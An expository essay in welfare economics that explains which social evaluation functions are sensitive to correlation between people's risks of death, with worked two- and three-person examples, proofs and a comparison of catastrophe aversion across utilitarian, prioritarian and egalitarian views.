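# Which social evaluation functions are sensitive to correlation between individuals' risks

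## What does it mean to be sensitive to correlation between people's risks?

Governments and regulators often have to choose between policies without knowing whom each policy will harm. Welfare economists and moral philosophers have proposed many *social evaluation functions*, which rank such policies by giving each one a number, with higher numbers for better policies. Utilitarian functions add up everyone's well-being. Others give extra weight to the badly off, count inequality as bad in itself, or treat many deaths in a single disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Suppose that each person has the same chance of dying under two policies, but people would die together under one and separately under the other. These functions disagree about whether one of the policies is better.

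The question matters in practice because a policy can change how correlated people's risks are as well as how large they are. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It may narrow the differences between good and bad drivers, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day.

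### Prospects and individual risks

A *prospect* is a table that gives each person's well-being in each possible state of the world, along with the probability of each state. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, lay policies out this way, with a row for each person and a column for each state. Each column is an outcome, which shows how everyone fares in that state, and each row is one person's lottery. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the idea to the decision theorist Leonard Savage, for whom a prospect was a mapping from states of the world to consequences. They also point out that people may disagree about the probabilities, which raises further problems. Here we assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

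The entries in the table measure well-being on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The argument does not depend on whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else, and Adler and Sanchirico say the same of their own argument.

A person's *individual risk* is her own probability of each level of well-being, regardless of what happens to others. (Statisticians call it the marginal distribution.) We find it by taking her row and adding up, for each number, the probabilities of the columns in which it appears. The result doesn't show which columns those were, so it leaves out *correlation*, which is the degree to which people's good and bad outcomes fall in the same states, for given individual risks.

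### The two-person example

Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of dying. Each has well-being 1 if alive and 0 if dead. There are four possible states, each with probability 1/4.

Under a *shared fate*, both die or neither does:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under *independent risks*, Ann's fate gives no clue to Bob's:

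| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under *opposite fates*, exactly one of them dies:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two passengers on one small aircraft nearly share the same fate, while two patients who toss a coin for the only dose of a drug they both need have opposite fates. Ann's row is the same in all three tables, and Bob's row always has two 1s and two 0s, in a different order each time. Bob could therefore know everything about his own chances and still not know which table describes his situation.

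The number of deaths, by contrast, varies a good deal:

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent risks | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Opposite fates | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expected number of deaths is 1 in every row, but the spread around it varies. The spread is widest under a shared fate and zero under opposite fates, where exactly one person dies and the only uncertainty is who.

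The contrast is much greater with more people. Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If the risks are independent, about 1,000 people die, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the toll is between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. The chance that nobody dies is smaller than 1 in $10^{434}$. If the million people all live or die together, nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000, and everybody dies in the remaining case. The expected toll is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 31,600. The counterpart of opposite fates is a draw that picks exactly 1,000 victims, so the toll is certain. Each person's own chance of death is 1 in 1,000 in all three cases.

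### The definition, and what has to stay fixed

A social evaluation function is *insensitive* to correlation if it gives two prospects the same value whenever each person faces the same individual risk in both. It is *sensitive* if it gives different values to at least one such pair of prospects.

A function is therefore sensitive to correlation if it values even one such pair differently, so no single example can show that it is insensitive. For instance, a rule that counts expected deaths and adds a penalty whenever more than ten people die gives the same value to all three of Ann and Bob's tables, but the million-person case shows that it is sensitive. A sensitive function may favour shared fates or opposite fates, and the definition does not require it to favour the same one in every case.

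"The same individual risk" means that each person has the same chance of every level of well-being, which includes how well off she is if she survives. Suppose that grief would reduce Ann's well-being to 0.8 if she outlived Bob, and likewise for him. Under opposite fates, each would then have an even chance of 0.8 or 0, for an expected well-being of 0.4. Under a shared fate, each would have an even chance of 1 or 0, for an expected well-being of 0.5. Someone who preferred the shared fate might just be choosing what is better for each of them, without having any view about correlation. To isolate correlation, we have to assume that a survivor gets 1 whether or not the other person lives. This assumption is artificial, because a real catastrophe harms its survivors and can prevent future people from existing, and a full assessment of a policy has to include those effects.

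The condition also applies to each person separately. Mongin and Pivato discuss a well-known example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. In one prospect, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a good outcome and which gets a bad one. In the other, the first person always gets the good outcome and the second always gets the bad one. Exactly one person does badly in every state of both prospects, so the totals match. But the second person's chance of the bad outcome rises from 1/2 to 1. Diamond's example therefore doesn't test sensitivity to correlation, because it changes the individual risks. The proper test compares opposite fates with a shared fate or with independent risks.

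*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) examines a weaker requirement, that two prospects are equally good if they match both in everyone's risk of death and in the probability of each total number of deaths. Insensitivity to correlation is stronger because it requires indifference whenever the individual risks match, however much the probabilities of the totals differ. A function can be sensitive to correlation and still meet the weaker requirement.

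### A formula for the chance of dying together

The usual measure of correlation is the coefficient $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two risks are independent. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two people's chances of dying, then, as Bernard and colleagues show,

$$P(\text{both die}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the chance of joint death under independence, and the second corrects for correlation. The formula follows from the definition of $r$. If a death is coded as 1 and a survival as 0, the covariance of the two numbers is the chance that both people die minus $p_1p_2$, and $r$ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square root in the formula). For Ann and Bob the right-hand side is $1/4 + r/4$, so the joint chance is 1/2 when $r$ is 1 (shared fate), 1/4 when $r$ is 0 (independent risks), and 0 when $r$ is −1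 (opposite fates).

With only two people, each of whom either lives or dies, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $r$ determine the probability of every outcome. For example, the chance that only the first person dies is $p_1$ minus the chance that both die. If a rise in $r$ adds one percentage point to the chance that both die, it must also add one point to the chance that neither dies and take two points from the chance that exactly one dies, because the individual risks stay fixed.

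Not every value of $r$ is attainable, because the chance that both people die cannot exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and cannot fall below zero or below $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, the risks are 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance of joint death lies between 0 and 1/4, and $r$ lies between about −0.58 and 0.58. In general, $r$ can reach 1 only if the two risks are equal, and −1 only if they add up to 1. Both are possible only when each risk is 1/2, which is why the two-person example uses that number. If someone's risk is 0 or 1, $r$ is undefined because its formula divides by zero. There is no correlation to measure in that case, since the individual risks already determine the chance of joint death.

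When risks are small, their correlation can be strongly positive but only slightly negative. If two people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, $r$ can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.001, because they would almost never both die even if their risks were independent.

Even small correlations can matter in a large population. The variance of the total number of deaths is the sum of everyone's individual variances plus a term for each pair of people, and a million people form about 500 billion pairs. If $r$ were 0.01 for every pair in the million-person example, the standard deviation of the number of deaths would rise from about 32 to about 3,160.

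### Why pairs are not enough

Once there are three people, the correlations between pairs no longer fix the whole pattern. Add Cleo to the example, with the same 1/2 chance of dying. In one possible pattern all three risks are independent. In another, which Bernard and colleagues construct, Ann's and Bob's risks are independent of each other and Cleo dies if exactly one of them does. Ann's fate alone is then no guide to Cleo's, and neither is Bob's alone, although the two together determine it completely. A third pattern reverses the second, putting a death for every survival and a survival for every death. Every pair has an $r$ of exactly 0 in all three patterns, yet the death tolls are quite different:

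| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Three deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Cleo dies if exactly one of the others does | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| The reverse pattern | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Even the variance of the death toll is 3/4 in every row, but the chance that all three people die is 1/8 in the first row, zero in the second and 1/4 in the third.

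Larger groups also face tighter limits on how far people's fates can diverge. Huber and Marić (2017), in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*, point out that three people with risks of 1/2 cannot have an $r$ of −0.4 for every pair, even though a table of correlations with those entries passes the standard mathematical test. Each person either lives or dies, so in every state at least two of the three have the same fate. The chances of a match, summed over the three pairs, must therefore be at least 1. When both risks are 1/2, the chance that two people's fates match is $(1+r)/2$. If $r$ is −0.4, this chance is 0.3, and the sum over the three pairs is 0.9, which is too low. The lowest $r$ that all three pairs can share is −1/3.

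Huber and Marić also describe every combination of pairwise correlations that is possible when all the risks are 1/2, for a group of any size. In the extreme cases, the group splits into two camps, everyone within a camp shares a fate, and the two camps have opposite fates. (One camp may be empty, in which case the whole group shares a fate.) All the other possible combinations are weighted averages of these.

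Three people's risks can all be negatively correlated with one another. A lottery that kills exactly one of three people, each with a 1/3 chance of dying, gives every pair an $r$ of −1/2. This is a counterexample to Bernard and colleagues' claim that if one risk correlates negatively with each of two others, those two must correlate positively with each other. The negative correlation weakens as the group grows. If a draw picks exactly 1,000 victims from a million people, all equally likely to be picked, $r$ is about −0.000001 for each pair.

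This is why the definition of insensitivity refers to individual risks and not to $r$. With more than two people, "correlation" has to mean the whole pattern of who dies in which states.

### Ex ante and ex post views

A prospect has rows and columns, and an evaluator has to decide which to deal with first. On an *ex ante view*, she first works along the rows to find each person's expected well-being, and then combines these numbers across people. On an *ex post view*, she first works down each column to value the whole outcome in that state, and then combines these values across states, usually by taking the expectation. In Adler and Sanchirico's notation, where $w$ is the rule for combining people's well-being, $u_i$ is the well-being of person $i$ and $E$ stands for expectation, the two procedures for three people are

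$$w(Eu_1, Eu_2, Eu_3) \quad \text{and} \quad E\,w(u_1, u_2, u_3).$$

Adler and Sanchirico stress that both procedures apply at the moment of choice, before anyone knows which state will come about. The name "ex post" is a little unfortunate, since it suggests a judgment made after the event.

They illustrate the difference with two policies for two people, Janet and John. The first policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The second gives each of them 400 units for certain. Suppose that both start from zero and that $w$ adds up the square roots of their well-being, so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. An ex post evaluator values the first policy at 30 however the coin lands and the second at 20 + 20 = 40, so she prefers the second. An ex ante evaluator first calculates that each person can expect 450 units under the first policy.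 The square root of 450 is about 21.2, so she values the first policy at about 42.4 and the second at 40, and she prefers the first. The evaluators use the same $w$ and accept the same probabilities, but they disagree because they apply $w$ and take expectations in a different order.

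## Which evaluations ignore correlation, and why?

The two evaluators who disagreed about Janet and John would both judge Ann and Bob's three tables equally good. The ex post evaluator ignores correlation only because she adds across people, and a small change to her rule would make her sensitive to it. But the ex ante evaluator could replace addition with almost any other rule and still ignore correlation.

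### Sums and expectations

Take an ex post rule that values an outcome by adding up one term per person, and write $g(u_i)$ for the term that person $i$ contributes. If $g(u)$ is just $u$, the rule is utilitarian. If $g$ rises with well-being but flattens out as it rises, a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, and the rule is prioritarian. In both cases the value of a prospect is the expectation of the sum, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

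$$E\sum_i g(u_i) = \sum_i E\,g(u_i).$$

This holds whether or not people's risks are independent, because the two sides add the same numbers in different orders. Each cell of the table contributes one number, $g$ of the entry multiplied by the probability of its column. The left-hand side adds these numbers column by column, and the right-hand side adds them row by row. Each term on the right depends only on how probable each level of well-being is in one person's row, not on which columns those levels appear in. So we can shuffle Bob's row in any way that preserves his individual risk without changing the prospect's value.

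For a utilitarian, the totals in Ann and Bob's tables are as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent risks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite fates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ex post prioritarian replaces every 1 with $g(1)$ and every 0 with $g(0)$. Each person then contributes an average of $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, so all three tables get the value $g(0) + g(1)$. With square roots this is 1, the same as the utilitarian value, but only because there are just two levels of well-being. Suppose Bob would have well-being 4 if he lived, while Ann would still have 1. Saving Bob is now worth four times as much as saving Ann to a utilitarian, but only twice as much to a prioritarian who uses square roots. For the prioritarian, a shared fate has a value of 3 or 0 with equal chances, and opposite fates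 have a value of 1 or 2 with equal chances. Both average 1.5. She therefore gives Bob's survival less weight relative to Ann's than the utilitarian does, but like him she is indifferent to whether Ann survives in the same states as Bob.

This makes policies much easier to evaluate. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, describe each person by her wealth $c_i$ and her chance of survival $p_i$. She has well-being $u(c_i)$ if she lives and $v(c_i)$ if she dies, where $v$ allows for the value of leaving a bequest. The ex post prioritarian value of a policy is then

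$$\sum_i \big[\,p_i\,g(u(c_i)) + (1-p_i)\,g(v(c_i))\,\big],$$

and the authors point out that the formula holds for any degree of correlation. A regulator can work out the value of making one person safer from that person's own circumstances. She doesn't need to know whether the hazard would strike everyone in the same year.

### Ex ante views, additive or not

An ex ante view first replaces each person's row with her expected well-being, which discards the information about correlation. Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 1/2 in all three tables, so the tables are equally good on any ex ante view.

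An ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots gets $2\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 1.41, whether Ann and Bob share a fate, face independent risks or have opposite fates. Ex ante maximin, which judges a prospect by the lowest expected well-being that anyone has, gives 1/2 in all three cases. Maximin is not additive, since improving Bob's chances adds no value if Ann's are worse, but its ex ante version is still insensitive to correlation. Ex post maximin is sensitive to it. This version takes the well-being of the worst-off person in each state and then averages across states, which gives 1/2 under a shared fate, 1/4 under independent risks and 0 under opposite fates. Non-additivity therefore affects whether ex post views are sensitive to correlation, but not whether ex ante views are.

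Ex ante views respond to how chances are divided between people. In Diamond's example, with outcomes of 1 and 0, the ex ante prioritarian values the coin toss at about 1.41 and the certain division at 1, while the ex post prioritarian values both at 1. But neither distinguishes Ann and Bob's three tables, which all divide chances in the same way.

Any rule that uses only individual risks ignores correlation by definition, whether or not it uses expectations. For example, a rule could use each person's median well-being, or the worst outcome each person could face. Cost-benefit analysis also ignores correlation. As Adler and colleagues define it, it adds up each person's *equivalent variation*, the change in her wealth under existing policy that would be just as good for her as the new policy. That change depends only on her own risks.

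Some economists mix the two approaches and value a prospect at $\lambda$ times its ex post value plus $1-\lambda$ times its ex ante value, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If two prospects have the same individual risks, their ex ante values are equal, so their mixed values differ by $\lambda$ times the difference in their ex post values. A mixture with positive $\lambda$ is therefore sensitive to correlation exactly when its ex post part is.

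### The converse: insensitive ex post views have to be additive

As we have seen, an additive ex post view ignores correlation. Among views that take the expectation across states, only additive ones do, and we can prove this using one coin toss and one swap of outcomes.

Suppose that an evaluator values each outcome at $w(a, b)$, where $a$ is Ann's well-being and $b$ is Bob's, and values a prospect at the expectation of $w$. Choose any two levels for Ann, $a$ and $a'$, and any two for Bob, $b$ and $b'$. Toss a fair coin to decide who gets what, and then exchange Bob's two entries:

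| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, in both prospects | $a$ | $a'$ |
| Bob, before the swap | $b$ | $b'$ |
| Bob, after the swap | $b'$ | $b$ |

Bob has an even chance of $b$ and $b'$ before and after, and nothing has happened to Ann. If the evaluator is insensitive to correlation, the two prospects must have the same value. Multiplying both sides by 2 gives

$$w(a,b) + w(a',b') = w(a,b') + w(a',b).$$

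We can rearrange this as $w(a,b) - w(a,b') = w(a',b) - w(a',b')$. In words, raising Bob from $b'$ to $b$ does the same amount of good whatever Ann's level is. To turn this into a sum, fix one pair of reference levels, $a_0$ and $b_0$, and put them in the place of $a'$ and $b'$. Then

$$w(a,b) = \big[w(a,b_0) - w(a_0,b_0)\big] + w(a_0,b).$$

The bracket depends on Ann's well-being alone and the last term on Bob's alone, so $w$ is additive.

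The same argument works for any number of people. If we let $b$ stand for the list of everyone's levels except Ann's, the swap separates Ann's term from a function of everyone else's well-being. We can then hold Ann at her reference level and separate Bob's term from the rest in the same way. Repeating this for each remaining person leaves a sum of one term per person.

If the evaluator is also impartial, so that exchanging Ann's and Bob's levels never changes the value of an outcome, their terms can differ only by a constant, and we can use the same $g$ for both. That leaves utilitarians, ex post prioritarians, and anyone who would give more weight to people who are already well off, because impartiality doesn't restrict the curvature of $g$. Egalitarians who take expectations of the value of outcomes are excluded, because for them the good done by helping Bob depends on how well off Ann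 is.

The result goes back to *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn 1965). Fishburn worked in operations research and was studying how people rate products, job candidates and so on by adding up their scores on several criteria, not justice between people. Such ratings depend on an assumption of independence that their users often leave unstated, and Fishburn proposed to define it using hypothetical gambles over combinations of attributes.

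The proof requires the "whole product sets" in the title, meaning that every level for Ann can occur with every level for Bob. Otherwise, the swap could create an impossible outcome. For example, the two patients who need the only dose of a drug can't both live, so the chance that only the first survives is her own chance of survival, and likewise for the second. Their individual risks therefore determine the probability of every outcome, so correlation can't vary and even a strict egalitarian is trivially insensitive to it.

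*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) uses Fishburn's result to show how a society could be required to ignore correlation even though its members care about it. Mori's individuals may have preferences about other people's outcomes, including a preference that the others fare equally. The only restriction is that each person is indifferent to how her own outcome is correlated with everyone else's. By Fishburn's result, her utility is then the sum of two parts, one for her own outcome and one for the others' outcomes.

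Mori adds a principle of *individual sovereignty*. If two lotteries give everyone else the same joint prospects, so that only one person's own prospects can differ, society must rank them as she does. Suppose that her own risk is the same in both as well, and that they differ only in how her good and bad outcomes line up with other people's. She is indifferent, so society has to be indifferent. Applying this to each person in turn forces society's utility to be additive, and Mori proves that it must be a weighted sum of what people get from their own outcomes. Their preferences about other people can affect the weights but nothing else. Somebody who wants her neighbours to share a fate cannot have society act on that wish. Of course, we might take this as a reason to doubt that society should defer to individuals so completely, and Mori presents the theorem as an argument that can run in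 that direction too. (The economist John Harsanyi had reached additivity by another route, from respect for people's preferences over whole prospects.)

### Ranking outcomes by their total is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that anyone who ranks outcomes by total well-being must ignore correlation. This is a mistake, and an easy one to make, because it is true of people who take the expectation of the total. But suppose that an evaluator takes the expectation of the square root of the total. A higher total always has a higher square root, so she agrees with the utilitarian about every pair of outcomes that could be had for certain. So does an evaluator who squares the total. Here is how the three of them value Ann and Bob's prospects:

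| | Total | Square root of total | Square of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Independent risks | 1 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Opposite fates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second evaluator prefers opposite fates and the third prefers a shared fate because, for both, how much good it does to save Bob depends on whether Ann is alive. If the evaluator takes the square root of total utility, saving him adds 1 if Ann is dead and only 0.41 if she is alive. The swap argument applies here, since $h(u_1 + u_2)$ is additive only if $h$ is a straight line.

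Ex post prioritarians also use a curve, but they apply it to each person's well-being before adding, whereas these evaluators apply it to the total. Adler and colleagues call the second procedure "ex post transformed" utilitarianism, and a prioritarian version uses both curves, valuing a prospect at $E\,h\big(\sum_i g(u_i)\big)$. They point out that in either version, the value of reducing one person's risk is undefined until we know how her survival is correlated with other people's.

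Their example has three people, Joe, Jane and Sally. Each has well-being 10 if alive and 5 if dead (again because of the bequest), and the evaluator takes the logarithm of the total. In a certain state of probability 1/4, Joe will die unless a policy saves him. If Jane and Sally also die in that state, the policy raises the total from 15 to 20, so it is worth $\tfrac14(\ln 20 - \ln 15)$, or about 0.072. If they survive in that state, the policy raises the total from 25 to 30 and is worth about 0.046. Joe's risk falls from 1/4 to 0 either way. The women need not be safer in the second case, since we can suppose that they die in some other state of probability 1/4, where Joe is safe with or without the policy. The three individual risks are then the same in both cases, yet saving Joe is worth over 50% more when he would have died with the others.

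Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, studies a whole family of evaluations that invite the same mistake. Whitmeyer asks how one could summarise a risk to several people or groups by a single number, a *certainty equivalent*, which is the uniform sure payoff that would be just as good. He imposes three requirements. The number may depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. It may not fall when the prospect improves. And adding the same unrelated, independent risk to two prospects may not reverse their ranking. He proves that every evaluation of this kind is an average of exponential (or "entropic") ones. Each of these takes some weighted total $Z$ of people's payoffs and values it at

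$$K_a(Z) = \frac{1}{a}\ln E\,e^{aZ}.$$

The number $a$ describes the evaluator's attitude to risk. She is averse to risk if $a$ is negative and attracted to it if $a$ is positive, and as $a$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the ordinary expectation. When there is no risk, the logarithm undoes the exponential and $K_a(Z)$ is just $Z$, whatever $a$ may be. Choices among certain outcomes therefore reveal nothing about $a$. With equal weights, so that $Z$ is Ann and Bob's average well-being, the values are:

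| | $a = -1$ | $a = 0$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Independent risks | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Opposite fates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The family also contains evaluations that use the exponential formula and still ignore correlation. Whitmeyer compares an evaluator who averages across people first, as in the table, with one who applies $K_a$ to each person separately and averages the results. The two agree about all certain outcomes. He tests them on a choice between a coin toss that gives one unit to one of two people and a sure half unit for each. With a negative $a$, the first evaluator is indifferent and the second prefers the sure division. This choice doesn't isolate correlation, because the sure division removes each person's individual risk. But on Ann and Bob's tables, the second evaluator gets 0.38 all three times because she uses only their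 separate chances. Her rule is not a counterexample to the converse proved above, because an average of two certainty equivalents is not the expectation of any value placed on outcomes, and the proof covers only such expectations.

None of the risk-averse evaluators in this family prefers a shared fate to opposite fates. Suppose Ann and Bob have any weights that add up to 1. Under a shared fate, the weighted total is 1 or 0, with equal chances. Under opposite fates, it is Ann's weight or Bob's weight, with equal chances, which has the same average and less spread. Whitmeyer proves a similar result for small risks in general. If two policies have the same expected total under the weights used for riskless outcomes, all risk-averse evaluators with those weights agree that the first is at least as good exactly when it makes no admissible weighted total more variable. So a risk-averse evaluator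 who wants people to share a fate must reject one of the three requirements. Egalitarians do, because they think no fixed set of weights ranks riskless outcomes correctly.

### One survivor out of two

In life-or-death cases with two people, a single number captures all of this. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, set the value of an outcome at 1 if both people live and 0 if both die, and classify ex post views by $\beta$, the value of an outcome in which exactly one of them lives. The expected values of the three tables are then 1/2 for a shared fate, $1/4 + \beta/2$ for independent risks, and $\beta$ for opposite fates:

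| | $\beta = 1/4$ | $\beta = 1/2$ | $\beta = 3/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent risks | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Opposite fates | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Shared and opposite fates for Ann and Bob are equally good only if $\beta = 1/2$. If $\beta$ is lower, the first death does more than half of the damage, so a shared fate is better. If $\beta$ is higher, the second death does more than half, so opposite fates are better. For the evaluator who took the square root of the total, $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, once we rescale her values to run from 0 to 1. For ex post maximin, $\beta$ is 0.

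People can choose the same $\beta$ for different reasons. One person may set it low because she thinks it unfair for one individual to live while the other dies, and another may set it low because the two are the only pilots who can fly a plane together. Both will rank the three tables the same way.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two people's chances of *survival*, the chance that exactly one survives is $p_1 + p_2$ minus twice the chance that both do. The value of any prospect is therefore

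$$\beta(p_1 + p_2) + (1 - 2\beta)\,P(\text{both survive}).$$

Correlation affects only the last factor, the chance that both survive, and its coefficient is zero only when $\beta$ is 1/2. If the risks are independent, that chance is $p_1p_2$, and the value becomes $\beta(p_1+p_2) + (1-2\beta)p_1p_2$, which depends only on the two survival chances. This is Bovens and Fleurbaey's finding that under independence every ex post view of this kind can be written as though it were an ex ante one.

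When risks are independent, an evaluator who is sensitive to correlation can rank prospects exactly as one who ignores it does. Suppose an evaluator has a $\beta$ of 0, so she thinks an outcome is worth something only if both people live. Under independence she ranks prospects by $p_1p_2$. This gives the same ranking as $\ln p_1 + \ln p_2$, which an ex ante prioritarian would use if she took logarithms instead of square roots. Both evaluators prefer survival chances of 0.5 and 0.5 to survival chances of 0.8 and 0.2, and nobody could tell from such choices that one cares about giving people equal chances while the other cares about keeping the pair together. Their rankings can differ when the risks are correlated. If each person has a survival chance of 1/2, the first evaluator values a shared fate at 1/2 and opposite fates at 0, while the second is indifferent between them.

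This also holds beyond the extreme case. Any $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2 ranks independent prospects in the same way as the sum of $\ln(p_i + k)$ over the two people, where $k = \beta/(1-2\beta)$. (Multiplying out $(p_1+k)(p_2+k)$ confirms this.) For example, if $\beta$ is 1/4, $k$ is 1/2. So all of these views look like a concern for people whose chances are poor. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, the product term changes sign, and the evaluator seems to *favour* unequal chances. This is consistent with Bovens and Fleurbaey's finding that there are more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims together in their restricted setting than in general. But the agreement partly depends on the restriction, and it can fail when risks are correlated.

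It also means that we should be careful with results that assume independence. Adler and colleagues assume it when they calculate what the transformed functions imply about individual risks, and they find the same pattern. When people have equal wealth, a convex $h$, which gets steeper as the total rises, favours equalising their chances of survival, and a concave $h$ favours making them less equal. Both findings are by-products of the evaluator's attitude to the total, and neither implies that she cares about dividing risk fairly.

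### Which functions are catastrophe averse?

Correlation makes the number of deaths more or less spread out, so we can also ask which of these functions favour less spread for the same expected number of deaths. Adler and colleagues settle this for six of them:

| Function | Value of a prospect | Catastrophe averse? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | sum of equivalent variations | No |
| Utilitarian | $E\sum_i u_i$ | No |
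| Ex ante prioritarian | $\sum_i g(E\,u_i)$ | No |
| Ex post prioritarian | $E\sum_i g(u_i)$ | No |
| Transformed utilitarian | $E\,h(\sum_i u_i)$ | If $h$ is strictly concave and wealth is equal |
| Transformed prioritarian | $E\,h(\sum_i g(u_i))$ | If $h$ is strictly concave and wealth is equal |

One example shows that the first four functions violate catastrophe aversion. Suppose there are $N$ people and $N$ equally likely states. Under the first policy, exactly one person dies in each state, a different person each time. Under the second, everybody dies in one state and nobody dies in the rest. Each person's chance of dying is $1/N$ under both policies, so the four functions give them equal values, but catastrophe aversion requires the first policy to be better.

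For the transformed utilitarian function, let $d$ people die if the disaster happens, and keep the expected number of deaths at $n$ by making its probability $n/d$. If everyone has well-being $u$ alive and $v$ dead, the value of the prospect is

$$h(Nu) - n\cdot\frac{h(Nu) - h(Nu - d(u-v))}{d}.$$

The fraction is the average loss per death in a disaster that kills $d$ people. When $h$ is strictly concave, each further death in the same disaster reduces value by more than the one before, so as $d$ rises, the average loss rises and the value of the prospect falls. For example, let $h$ be the square root, and let each of 100 people have well-being 1 if they live and 0 if they die. With one expected death, a single certain death has a value of about 9.950, a 1 in 50 chance of 50 deaths about 9.941, and a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths exactly 9.9. The result extends to any increase in spread that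 keeps the expected number of deaths the same, and replacing $u$ and $v$ with $g(u)$ and $g(v)$ gives the prioritarian version.

Equal wealth matters because, without it, the total depends on *who* dies as well as on how many. If one person has much more well-being to lose than either of two others, that person's certain death could be worse than an even chance that both of the others die, even if the evaluator's $h$ is concave.

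The verdict on the first four functions also depends on our being able to vary the correlation. Adler and colleagues observe that if every policy under comparison has independent risks, and people are equally wealthy, cost-benefit analysis and ex ante prioritarianism favour the more catastrophic policy. If Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live, there is exactly one death. If each instead has an independent 1/2 chance of dying, there may be none, one or two. The ex ante prioritarian's value rises from 1 to 1.41 because the risk is divided more equally, which in this case also widens the spread of deaths.

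Whether a transformed function is catastrophe averse depends on $h$, and one well-known choice can make it favor catastrophes instead. Marc Fleurbaey proposed valuing each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For a utilitarian this is average well-being, so $h$ is a straight line and the evaluator is indifferent between the large disaster and the scattered deaths. For a prioritarian $h$ is strictly convex, and she prefers the disaster when everyone has equal wealth.

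## Why do ex post egalitarians prefer that people share one fate?

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. If Ann and Bob share a fate, they end up equally well off whatever happens. If their risks are independent, they have a 1/2 chance of ending up unequal, and if their fates are opposite, they are certain to. So anyone who judges whole outcomes first, and counts inequality against them, has a reason to prefer the shared fate. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, credits this observation to the philosopher John Broome. The strength of the reason depends on how much inequality takes away from an outcome.

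### The equally distributed equivalent

This measure is the *equally distributed equivalent* of an outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the outcome if everyone had it. If Ann has well-being 1 and Bob has 0, a utilitarian puts it at 1/2. Someone averse to inequality puts it lower, because she would accept a somewhat smaller total in exchange for more equality. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, takes the measure from earlier work by the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson.

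A common way to calculate it starts from an increasing, strictly concave function $\varphi$, which plays the same part as $g$ in the prioritarian formula. For $n$ people,

$$e(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \varphi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(u_i)\Big).$$

We apply $\varphi$ to each person's well-being, take the average, and apply the inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to a level of well-being. If $\varphi$ is the square root and one of two people survives, the average of $\sqrt1$ and $\sqrt0$ is 1/2, which $\varphi^{-1}$ squares to give 0.25. If everyone has the same level, the formula returns that level.

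Fleurbaey's criterion values a prospect at the expectation of this number across states. With the square root, it gives:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent risks | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Opposite fates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Expected average well-being is 0.5 in every row, so the prospects differ in value only because of inequality. An outcome with one survivor has an average of 0.5 and an equally distributed equivalent of 0.25, so inequality lowers its value by 0.25. The value of each prospect is therefore 0.5 minus 0.25 times the chance that exactly one person dies.

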